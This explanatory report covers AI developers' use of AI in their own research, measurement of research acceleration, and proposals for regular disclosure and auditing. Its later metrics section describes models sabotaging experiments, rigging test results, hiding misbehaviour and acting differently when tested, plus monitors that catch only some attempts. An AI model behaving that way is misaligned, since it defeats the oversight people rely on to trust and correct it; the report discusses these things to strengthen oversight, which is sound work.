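# What AI developers publish about AI's role in their own research, and the case for regular outside visibility

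## AI-assisted AI research and why outsiders cannot see it

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of researching and building AI systems. It ranges from a programmer accepting a line of code that a model suggests to a group of agents planning experiments, running them and writing up the results with nobody watching. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a terminal. As early as 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reported that AI systems were writing most of the code inside the companies that build them, which had not been the case a year earlier. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and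 Jack Clark of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

How much this speeds up AI progress is disputed. A few companies hold most of the evidence, and outsiders depend on what *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information" (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026).

### How developers build a frontier model

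A frontier model is one that ranks among the most capable AI models when its developer finishes it. Today's frontier models are large neural networks that gain their abilities through training rather than hand-written code. The developer trains the network first on huge amounts of text and other data, which adjusts billions of internal numbers, and then on tasks with scored answers. A large training run can take three months or more. Much of the human work comes before and around that run, in finding out what should go into it.

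Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. Their accounts fit a loop of forming an idea, testing it and interpreting the result. For example, a researcher might suspect that a change to the network's design would let it learn more from the same data. She plans a test, writes a small prototype, fixes it when it crashes, books time on a cluster of chips and watches the run for faults. She then decides whether the result supports her idea or only reflects a quirk of the setup, and her next idea builds on that conclusion. The steps rarely follow this order neatly, because a bug or a strange result starts a smaller loop of guessing and testing within the larger one. One interviewee allowed for about five rounds of debugging on a fairly complex method.

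All eight interviewees told Owen that engineering and debugging are important and take a lot of time. Six stressed that choosing the right idea is very important, but their descriptions suggest that they spend few hours on that alone.

AI contributes most to the parts of research that take up the most working hours. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. In 2024, two of Owen's interviewees predicted that agents would turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments within five years, and the others thought that too optimistic. Less than two years later, Anthropic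 claimed that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. That is the company's own judgement, but it goes well beyond what most of the interviewees expected in 2024.

Models also produce training material. An employee of a frontier company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks used to train later models. Developers also use models to filter training data and grade answers on a scale no human staff could match.

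The evidence is more mixed for the rest of the research loop. Models draw charts and spot patterns across experiments, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) found little data on how well models monitor large training runs. Researchers have shown that a model can sometimes beat experts at predicting which of two research ideas will score better on benchmarks, but Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. OpenAI's GPT-6 also fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

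### Automation, uplift and acceleration

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release, and it is where AI R&D automation happens. Uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI help than without it. The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in an earlier period, and it is meaningful only if that period is stated. A factor of 2 means that one year now brings as much progress as two years did in the earlier period.

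A company can automate much of its AI research without speeding it up much. If agents write 90% of the code, but researchers still have to wait as long for chips and for the same few people to decide what to try, the next model will be ready at about the same time as it would have been without the agents.

Figures from November 2026 show how much uplift and acceleration can differ. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models and developers' risk claims, had spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic from the inside. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Using Anthropic's data, METR estimated that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was about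 2 times as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3. METR gave the staff answers very little weight, partly because people had put little effort into answering and partly because one person's productivity gain does not produce an equal gain for the company.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems designing and building more capable successors with little or no human help. AI research can speed up without RSI. Anthropic's researchers told METR that their work advances mainly with AI assistance and that fully autonomous contributions still play a minor role. RSI also would not guarantee acceleration, since a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if each advance were harder to find than the last.

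Once AI does all the research, each advance enlarges the automated workforce, but the remaining advances get harder. Chan and colleagues, in their September paper, describe the balance between these effects with one quantity, r, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the growing workforce and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, the pace holds steady, and if r is above 1, the pace keeps rising for as long as r stays there. The paper cites historical estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI, based on limited data and stylised models. Those values describe a fully automated laboratory, which nobody has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a back-of-the-envelope calculation for present conditions and concludes that the feedback loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration by themselves,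 though they appear to be strengthening.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

Why a large uplift in one task yields a small one overall is a matter of simple arithmetic, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of total working time that a tool speeds up, and N the factor by which it does so. The speed-up of the whole is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

and however large N grows, S cannot pass 1/(1 − p). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, puts AI agents in the place of the computer processors for which Gene Amdahl devised the rule.

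Suppose coding takes half of all research time, and AI makes it 10 times faster while nothing else changes. Coding then takes 0.05 of the original total, and the other work still takes 0.5. The new total is 0.55, so research is 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. Speeding up coding further would add little, because the other work now takes 91% of research time. Even instant coding would make research only twice as fast as it was originally.

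| Share of time that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share runs 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

The formula also works in reverse, as a check on large claims. For someone to be 12 times as productive across a whole job, AI must speed up work that used to take at least eleven twelfths of the job's hours, even if it does that work instantly.

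As Anthropic staff used AI to write more code, human review of that code became the new bottleneck.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that "nothing else changes", because people write more code when coding takes less effort. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged (added to the shared codebase) 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That would mean eight times as many research results if each result needed a fixed amount of code, but Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the extra code went into exploratory tools and long-deferred repairs that staff would otherwise have skipped. Kwa (2026), writing for himself and not for METR, ran the same figure through standard economic models. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, all of the models give an uplift above 2 for Anthropic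 researchers from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with him.

The share p can also change. Toner and colleagues describe workshop participants who expect AI to take over the remaining tasks one by one, which would keep raising the ceiling. Others expect progress to keep requiring new kinds of human contribution, which would hold the ceiling down. Hours are also a poor measure of value if a few hours spent choosing an idea determine whether the next month of coding is worth doing.

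### Four kinds of measure

The figures that developers publish fall into four kinds, and much confusion comes from reading one kind as another.

Activity measures count what AI systems produce or consume, such as lines of code, agents running, or tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate). A company can collect these measures easily and with some precision. They show how much AI the company uses, but not whether the output was good or needed.

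Task success is the share of assigned jobs that an AI system completes properly. This measure comes closer to usefulness, but somebody has to decide what counts as success, and the mix of jobs changes as people learn what to hand over. In Anthropic's published success rates for coding sessions, another Claude model judges success.

Staff opinion covers polls and interviews in which employees estimate how much more productive AI makes them. Employees notice things that logs don't record, such as whether an agent's suggestion saved a week of work, but they are poor at judging what they would have done without AI. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic said it expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse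 questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

The usual way to measure the overall pace of AI progress is to combine many benchmark scores into one capability index, plot it over time and look for a change of slope. This measures the pace directly but cannot identify what caused a change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four capability metrics and compared how well each predicted data it had not seen. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI traced to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A better type of model can speed up progress whether people or AI systems did the research behind it.

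### Why public benchmarks cannot settle it

Benchmarks are standard sets of test tasks that anyone with access to a model can run, so they seem like the obvious way to get around company secrecy.

Their first shortcoming is that they mostly cover publicly available models, while developers use new models internally before release. METR's assessment included several unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter commentary on the assessment, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could support the view that there was a single jump in 2026 and an otherwise unchanged trend, but he thinks this view fails once the internal models are included. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 for its acceleration, while METR's benchmark calculation, which used data from newer unreleased models, came to 1.9. The difference is modest and well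 within METR's margin of error, but an outsider without that data could not have found it.

A score shows what a finished model can do on a test, but not who wrote the training code or how many researcher-hours it took. Anthropic acknowledges this in its essay and gives it as the reason for publishing internal data.

Benchmarks that test AI research skills directly get somewhat closer, but they focus heavily on software engineering. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for generating research ideas or setting the direction of a research programme. They explain that good ones are hard to make because a realistic test would need a developer's actual codebase, datasets and records of past experiments, which are proprietary. Any public substitute may end up in the training data of the models being tested. Even a sound score may not predict performance in real work, where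 instructions are vague and tasks depend on other people.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made much the same complaint in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that outside observers and policymakers struggle to gauge the rate of progress because most research happens within the laboratories.

### Three levels of checking

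Since the evidence comes from the companies, the useful thing to ask of any figure is who besides the company has looked at it.

A company's statement about its research, such as Anthropic's June essay, rests on data that the company gathered, selected and interpreted. Such statements can be candid, and Anthropic attached caveats to its figures that a critic would have raised. But the company decides which numbers to leave out, and Toner and colleagues point out that it may have reasons to favour a particular story, such as attracting investors.

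In May 2026 METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, the periodic document in which the company argues how large the risks from its models are. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A reviewer who has only the document can find gaps in the argument and assess whether the evidence supports it, but will find it much harder to tell whether the underlying numbers are right or what the company left out.

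An assessor needs access to the company's data to do that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information about training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. The two kinds of check can also be combined. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, the reviewers had a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

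Giving an assessor access to information does not make it public. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

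## The argument for regular publication and the objections to it

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so AI progress can speed up inside a company for months before the effect appears in any product. Toner and colleagues point out that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer if automated research becomes important to its competitive position.

For example, three of the unreleased models behind METR's estimate for Anthropic were better than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August 2026, about three months before METR published, IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington) looked for signs of a speed-up and found mixed evidence. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested a steeper trend since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent change. The two sets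 of tests differ, which may explain part of the gap, but someone who trusted only the independent scores would have had no reason to think the trend had changed.

If AI research speeds up out of public view, people outside the companies doing it have less time to respond. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the work of Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, who studies how AI progress could surge once AI systems do the research. Such a surge would leave less time to deal with every other AI risk, from job losses to authoritarian misuse. IFP gives the example of Claude Mythos, whose release brought a marked jump in the hacking ability of frontier models. In IFP's worst case, jumps of that size could come every week or every day, too fast for anyone to prepare defences.

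A model that is very good at AI research might still need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it could do much in other fields. Toner and colleagues think such a lag could give governments time to act. Governments could use that time only if someone outside the company knew it had started.

That knowledge would have to come from the developers. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper from October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. Developers used to be more open. IFP recalls that in 2020 OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training recipe and data, and that in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws,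 which relate computing power and data to a model's capabilities.

An occasional announcement doesn't show how fast AI's share of the research is growing. Suppose two companies each announce that AI does 26% of their research. At the first, the share was 24% a year ago and 25% six months ago, while at the second it was 3% and then 9%. The announcements are identical, but the second company's share is roughly tripling every six months. Distinguishing a steady rise from an accelerating one takes at least three measurements, and more if they are noisy. A fixed timetable also stops a company from publishing only after a quarter when its figures look good.

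How often developers should publish depends on how fast AI research is progressing. At an acceleration factor of 2, outsiders would miss two years of progress at the earlier pace between annual reports, and six months between quarterly ones. At a factor of 10, they would miss two and a half years even between quarterly reports. Annual reports would therefore lose their value when progress is fastest, which is when people would need them most.

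### Indicators that may not settle the argument

Toner and colleagues share the worry about hidden acceleration but are less hopeful about how much data can help. Their CSET report is based on a closed workshop held in July 2025 with people from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible but disagreed widely about how likely it is. The report warns of "major strategic surprise" because an enormous acceleration could take place in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the company.

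Data might not show in advance whether this was coming, because people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau can both explain away unwelcome evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, the first group could blame a shortage of good software tools, while the second could see a limit on the models' general intelligence. When AI takes over more research tasks, the first group sees a feedback loop strengthening, while the second sees AI using up the tasks that are easy to describe and check, with the hard ones still to come.

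Readers could not tell the report's "explosion" scenario from its "fizzle" scenario using a published series that showed only the share of research AI does, because that share rises in both. In the explosion, the boost to productivity climbs from perhaps 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. In the fizzle, the returns to research effort are too low to sustain that climb, and capabilities level off early. To tell the scenarios apart, readers would also need to know how fast the models were improving and how much computing power and labour the company was putting in.

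CSET concludes that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, but that better indicators would still be valuable. Outsiders could use them to learn how much work AI does now and whether progress has recently sped up, even if nobody could predict where it will end. This is a weaker case for publication than the promise of early warning, but it is easier to defend.

IFP reaches a similar position by asking what governments can usefully do while they remain uncertain. By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter relied on two claims, that full automation is close and that it would be dangerous. IFP found some empirical support for the first and thought the second was harder to measure. It wanted better evidence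 for both than open letters and companies' private studies provide.

IFP thinks early measures should impose little burden or bring clear benefits even if the danger never materialises. Transparency meets that test well. IFP also worries that if serious harm comes before any preparation, a frightened public may demand action and get a crude measure, such as a ban on AI data centres.

### How the demand has grown since 2024

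Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, disagreed about California's AI safety bill SB 1047. In October 2024, weeks after the governor vetoed it, they published a joint proposal, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024). They asked companies to tell the public when they first observe that a model has reached a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan.

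Kokotajlo and Ball also wanted companies to publish the goals they train their models to follow and their safety cases, which are arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Their fourth request was protection for whistleblowers. They wrote that the companies all professed to want democratic decisions about AI, but that democratic deliberation is impossible if the public and even many experts have no idea what the companies are building. The same month, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society.

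The following year, calls for disclosure began to address timing. In May 2025 Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that the public should hear about new capabilities sooner after companies notice them. That July, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposed requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, which describe a model's testing and risks.

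In 2026, calls for disclosure widened from what models can do to how companies build them. CSET asked for indicators of research automation in January. By the end of September, Chan and colleagues wanted governments to require frontier companies to report key figures on automation and the pace of progress, and to supervise the companies through embedded auditors. Anthropic made a similar case that month in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic calls for more transparency as AI begins to build itself*. It wanted to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" and promised to continue releasing measurements. A leading developer was now making a request that a former OpenAI employee and a policy analyst had made two years earlier, though its disclosures would be voluntary and use measures it designed itself.

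Kokotajlo and Ball have developed the idea differently. Ball argues for private auditors, while Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, wants almost everything made public.

### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI and limit how fast it advances. The plan centres on "total research transparency". The public could immediately see almost anything that an AI researcher inside a company can see, such as training code, network designs and experimental results. Outsiders could also buy computing time and run their own experiments on the newest models. Only a few things would stay secret, chiefly the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), customer data and part of the training data.

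Much of the argument for publication is that it would let outsiders judge whether a practice is safe. Today, officials who want to regulate a training method have to consult experts with current knowledge, nearly all of whom work for the companies concerned. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could check the safety arguments and point out mistakes. They could also see whether a company was breaking an agreed rule or training a model to secretly serve the company's interests.

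Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a member of METR's staff, supports this with experience from METR's Frontier Risk Report, a review of risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to justify in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish bore on the risk of models pursuing unwanted goals. It therefore sent narrow questions and could not make even basic requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the material, and when the group could consult more peers, they raised a whole set of considerations it had missed. A friend of the blogger compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

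Full openness would also reduce what companies gain from racing. A better algorithm is valuable to a company largely because its competitors don't have it. If they could all read about it the same day, the company would have much less reason to hurry, or to adopt a dangerous technique to get ahead.

The plan has very large drawbacks, which its designers acknowledge. They roughly guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under total transparency, 47% if researchers worked behind a security boundary and released filtered reports, and 14% if researchers and auditors were sealed inside. They also expect some "safety theatre", because companies that cannot keep their results private may avoid research that could embarrass them. Leading companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.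 The METR blogger likes the idea but expects the world to settle for a more limited system of outside auditing.

The AI Futures Project accepts the leaks because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. That judgement depends heavily on the rest of Plan A, which includes an international agreement to limit the pace of AI development and track computing power. Under such an agreement, a leaked algorithm is manageable. A single company that published its methods today, without the agreement, would help everyone else go faster.

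Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues nearly the opposite about secrecy. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he says that laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect both their weights and their research secrets, since China could otherwise steal a superintelligent system in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Yet his lectures from the same month, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), include transparency among the steps to begin immediately. These positions are compatible if the public learns how fast a laboratory is progressing but not the methods it uses.

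### Separating methods from rates

Most of the worry about helping rivals concerns methods, because competitors can copy a training technique or a network design. If a company publishes only a rate or a total, such as how fast its models improve or the share of research tasks that AI completes, competitors learn that something is working but not what it is. Kokotajlo and Ball based their 2024 proposal on this distinction, asking companies to disclose that a model had reached a capability but not how.

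Some figures fall between the two. IFP would like companies to publish how they divide their computing power among the stages of training, and how much each stage has contributed to recent progress. A competitor could use that breakdown to decide how to allocate its own chips. IFP replies that most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably know the general technical picture already, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs the company's commercial concerns. The first claim is a guess, and it is weakest for the newest discoveries, some of which IFP accepts should stay private.

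Even a rate published without any detail can be useful to a competitor. A company that learns a rival has doubled its pace with AI agents has good reason to spend more on agents. The Foundation for American Innovation essay suggested that a government institute could announce a new capability without naming the laboratory. That would offer limited protection, because there are so few frontier developers that an informed reader could often guess which one it was.

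Giving different audiences different amounts of detail would work better. Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which the government receives sensitive details and the public gets a more general report. In their paper on metrics, Chan and colleagues likewise say that companies could share some measurements only with governments or outside auditors. The public then has to trust whoever saw the rest. For example, according to Rodriguez, METR acknowledged that the redactions in its assessment of Anthropic make readers rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

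A company could also wait before publishing details of how it allocated its chips. The delay would limit the harm to the company, because last year's allocation is less useful to a competitor than this month's. Delaying the headline rates would be a mistake, because their purpose is to give people time to respond.

### Could the figures intensify a race?

Publishing rates of progress could intensify competition even if methods stay secret. When a company reports that its rate of progress has doubled, rival companies and governments may cut corners to keep up. Chan and colleagues warn in their September paper that even the prospect of a decisive lead in AI could provoke international conflict. Publishing rates alone lets everyone see who is ahead but doesn't reduce the value of a lead. Publishing methods would at least reduce it, because the lead would be harder to keep.

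However, the race is already happening without regular figures. OpenAI has publicly set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. Companies also learn about each other from product releases and people who change jobs. Governments and the public have fewer such sources, so they would probably gain more from published figures than competitors would. Any agreement to slow down would also need such figures, since no company will hold back for long if it cannot tell whether the others are doing the same.

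Publishing the figures might calm people if the rate is lower than rumoured, but could alarm them if it is higher. The objection that publication would encourage racing is a better argument for releasing all companies' figures on the same day, with the same definitions, than for releasing nothing. When one company announces a large number alone, it looks like a challenge to competitors, who cannot tell how their own position compares.

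### Advertising and managed numbers

A company that says its AI is building its next AI is also promoting its product. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said that early versions of the model had helped to improve its training and support its release, which was informative but also made the product sound remarkable. Private conversations persuaded Toner and colleagues that the heavy use of AI inside frontier companies was real and not just marketing. Even so, a company seeking investors has a reason to choose its most impressive figures to publish.

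Companies can also be tempted to understate how much AI speeds up their research. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic plans to have stronger protections against theft and closer monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. A company with a rule like that has a reason to report a small speedup to its safety reviewers and a large one to its investors, so outsiders can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed percentage from whatever the company publishes.

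Ball's remedy is auditing. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026), he asks readers to imagine a law requiring Walmart to publish its income in a world without auditors. Walmart could comply by publishing a number that nobody could check. He was writing about companies' safety policies, but the comparison fits automation figures even better. Ball doubts that officials could write good technical standards for AI, and he likes the financial model because private firms do the auditing under public oversight. He estimates that a financial audit costs a listed company less than 0.1% of its revenue on average, a rough figure from an AI analysis of company filings and a few web searches. An audit of AI research could cost more because the field has no agreed equivalent of accounting rules yet.

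A measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. This can happen even when the figure is accurate and an auditor might confirm it. For example, a company that wanted to report a larger share of AI-written code could let its agents write longer programs. A company that wanted to avoid reporting work "with no human in the loop" could pay someone to approve the work without reviewing it.

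Several measures are harder to manipulate than one. Chan and colleagues propose 14 so that each can make up for weaknesses in the others. If the share of AI-written code doubled while researchers spent as many hours programming as before, somebody would ask why. Skewing all the numbers consistently takes more effort and involves more employees, any of whom might object or tell outsiders.

Measures also go out of date. Toner and colleagues worry that a legal requirement could lock in the wrong ones while understanding is still improving, but a company that is free to change its definitions can hide an awkward trend. When a measure changes, AI developers could publish the old and new versions side by side for a while, as statistical offices often do when they revise a price index.

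### Ambiguity and the burden on careful companies

Published figures can unintentionally mislead people. The summary of the September paper by Chan and colleagues puts two companies' claims next to each other. Anthropic reported that AI completes 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete tasks that would take its staff days. Both claims are self-reported, and they don't show which company has automated more, because one describes a share of the work and the other the length of a task, though a newspaper reader could easily place them on the same scale.

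Common definitions would remove much of this confusion, and each company could publish its method and margin of error with the number. Some ambiguity would remain, since the two camps at CSET's workshop would interpret even a perfect series of figures differently. That is a reason to explain the figures carefully, since people would keep guessing if companies withheld them.

The objection that publication burdens careful companies is harder to answer. Developers that measure their automation honestly must pay for the work and answer for the results, and they may look less safe to a casual reader than developers that publish nothing. IFP says that early policies should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, yet it opposes a legal duty to disclose these metrics. It wants employees to press their managers to publish and industry bodies to establish a norm, and it would legally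 require public disclosure only for matters of risk management. Under that approach, a company could ignore the norm and keep its advantage over those that publish.

Chan and colleagues would require frontier companies to report, which would address the free-rider problem. Participants with government experience at CSET's workshop saw a drawback to mandatory reporting. They praised how willingly companies already share information with agencies in informal conversations, and Toner and colleagues caution that strict rules could give legal departments more say over what companies disclose.

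## What outside researchers have asked developers to report

In March 2025, METR advised the White House, which was drafting its AI Action Plan, to measure how far leading US developers had automated their research and how heavily they relied on AI. That June, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* METR describes it on its *Featured Research* page as a set of areas for openness about risk, with specific technical questions that a developer could answer.

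Companies can answer some questions in their own words, such as how they would respond to a misbehaving model, but tracking a trend takes numbers with fixed definitions. In March 2026, researchers at GovAI, a policy institute, and the University of Oxford proposed 14 such metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). The metrics cover how much research AI does, how fast AI progresses and how well people can still supervise the work. The paper defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. If agents start producing three times as much code while reviewers check the same amount as before, the gap widens.

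### Tests and surveys

Scores on AI research benchmarks are among the easiest metrics to collect, and developers already publish many of them. Chan and colleagues want more tests of safety research, so that outsiders can compare it with capabilities research. They think safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. A company could compare its models' scores on the two kinds of task, or ask its safety and training teams how much AI helps them. If the training teams reported a threefold gain and the safety teams a 50% gain, the company would have reason to move chips or people to safety research.

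Trials are more informative than benchmarks but cost much more. In a trial, the company gives the same research tasks to people alone, to AI systems alone and to people working with AI. If the AI systems do best alone, the company could probably automate more of that work. If people working with AI do best, people still contribute something, but what they contribute depends on the trial's rules. For example, if their main job is to check the AI's output, a better result shows that the checking is worthwhile. The result also depends on who takes part, since an agent that beats a new graduate may lose to a specialist.

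Compute efficiency tracks progress more directly. It measures how much less computing power a developer needs each year to reach a fixed score, so needing half as much counts as a twofold gain. The measure can miss a plateau, because the computing power needed to score 50% may keep falling while the best score anyone can reach stays at 75%. It also depends on the scale of training. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale 30 times larger.

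A company can test its oversight by instructing a model to sabotage experiments or rig test results inside a copy of the company's systems, then counting how many attempts the monitors catch. METR's *Updates* list similar exercises in 2026 at Anthropic and OpenAI. Each exercise lasted three weeks and found new vulnerabilities. The catch rate doesn't show whether a model would try sabotage without instructions. Misalignment tests look for that tendency, but frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour.

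Staff surveys are easy to run. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how many hours a week AI saves them on each kind of task and whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Researchers may overstate the benefit while the tools are new and stop noticing it once they are used to them. If AI takes over a task completely, they may leave it out because they no longer think of it as part of their job. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median self-reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the actual increase was so large.

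Staff would complete a different survey when they sign off on major decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing chips between teams or deploying a model. They would record whether AI had supplied the options, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. They might play down AI's part to protect their reputations. But few other metrics cover how a company chooses what to do, and a company could automate nearly all its coding without handing any of those choices to AI.

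### Working hours, errors and money

Chan and colleagues also propose software that classifies the activity on researchers' screens and adds up the hours spent on coding, designing experiments, meetings, directing agents and reviewing their output. A move from writing code to reviewing it would be strong evidence of automation. These records would also help outsiders estimate the share of working time in the bottleneck formula. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and it would raise privacy concerns. Hours can also shift because the company changed its priorities, rather than because of automation.

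To track errors, a company would randomly sample AI-generated code changes and analyses and record whether a person had reviewed each one, what faults emerged, when, and how serious they were. If the fault rate rises while the amount of review stays the same, AI's work probably needs more oversight. Bugs in code are fairly easy to define, but reasonable people disagree about what counts as a flaw in a scientific analysis, and such flaws may surface only long after publication. A company's checks may also catch human mistakes better than AI mistakes.

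AI subversion incidents are cases in which an AI system tries to undermine real research work, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding its own misbehaviour. For each incident, the company would log the task, the model, the severity, how it detected the attempt, and whether the model seemed to be pursuing a goal or to have misunderstood its instructions. The number of incidents is hard to interpret alone because models may evade detection. Ten detected incidents would suggest about 20 attempts if the monitors catch half of all attempts, but about 50 if they catch a fifth. Publishing the catch rate from the sabotage tests alongside the incidents would help, although a model told to misbehave in a test may be easier to catch than one that misbehaves unprompted.

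The capital share of research spending comes from the accounts:

capital share = computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

As AI takes over work from people, a company's capital share, the percentage of its research budget spent on computing power, should rise. But a company that spends $6 billion on computing power and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%, and spending another $4 billion on a larger training run would raise it to 83% even if AI did no more of the research than before.

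Chan and colleagues want developers to report how they divide computing power among the stages of training, experiments, internal inference (running finished models inside the company, for instance as coding agents) and service to customers. If internal inference grows faster than service to customers, the company is probably automating more of its research, but if both grow together, the company may just be getting bigger.

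Headcount is harder to interpret because automation could reduce the number of researchers a company needs, but could also make researchers more valuable for as long as some tasks still need a person. Lists of what AI systems may do without approval are easier to interpret, but exceptions may be common and a required approval may be a formality.

The table gives the ratings that Chan and colleagues assign to all 14 metrics.

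| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Suggested for confidential reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Experimental* | | | |
| Scores on AI research tests | High | Low | |
| Trials comparing people, AI and both together | Moderate | Low to moderate | |
| Sabotage tests of oversight | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | |
| Misalignment tests | High | Low to moderate | |
| Compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | |
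| *Survey-based* | | | |
| Staff views on productivity | High | Low | |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Yes |
| *Operational* | | | |
| Researchers' use of time | Moderate | Low to moderate | |
| Faults in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | |
| AI subversion incidents | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Yes |
| *Organisational* | | | |
| Researcher headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | |
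| Distribution of computing power | Moderate to high | High | Yes |
| Capital share | High | Moderate | Yes |
| AI permission lists | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | |

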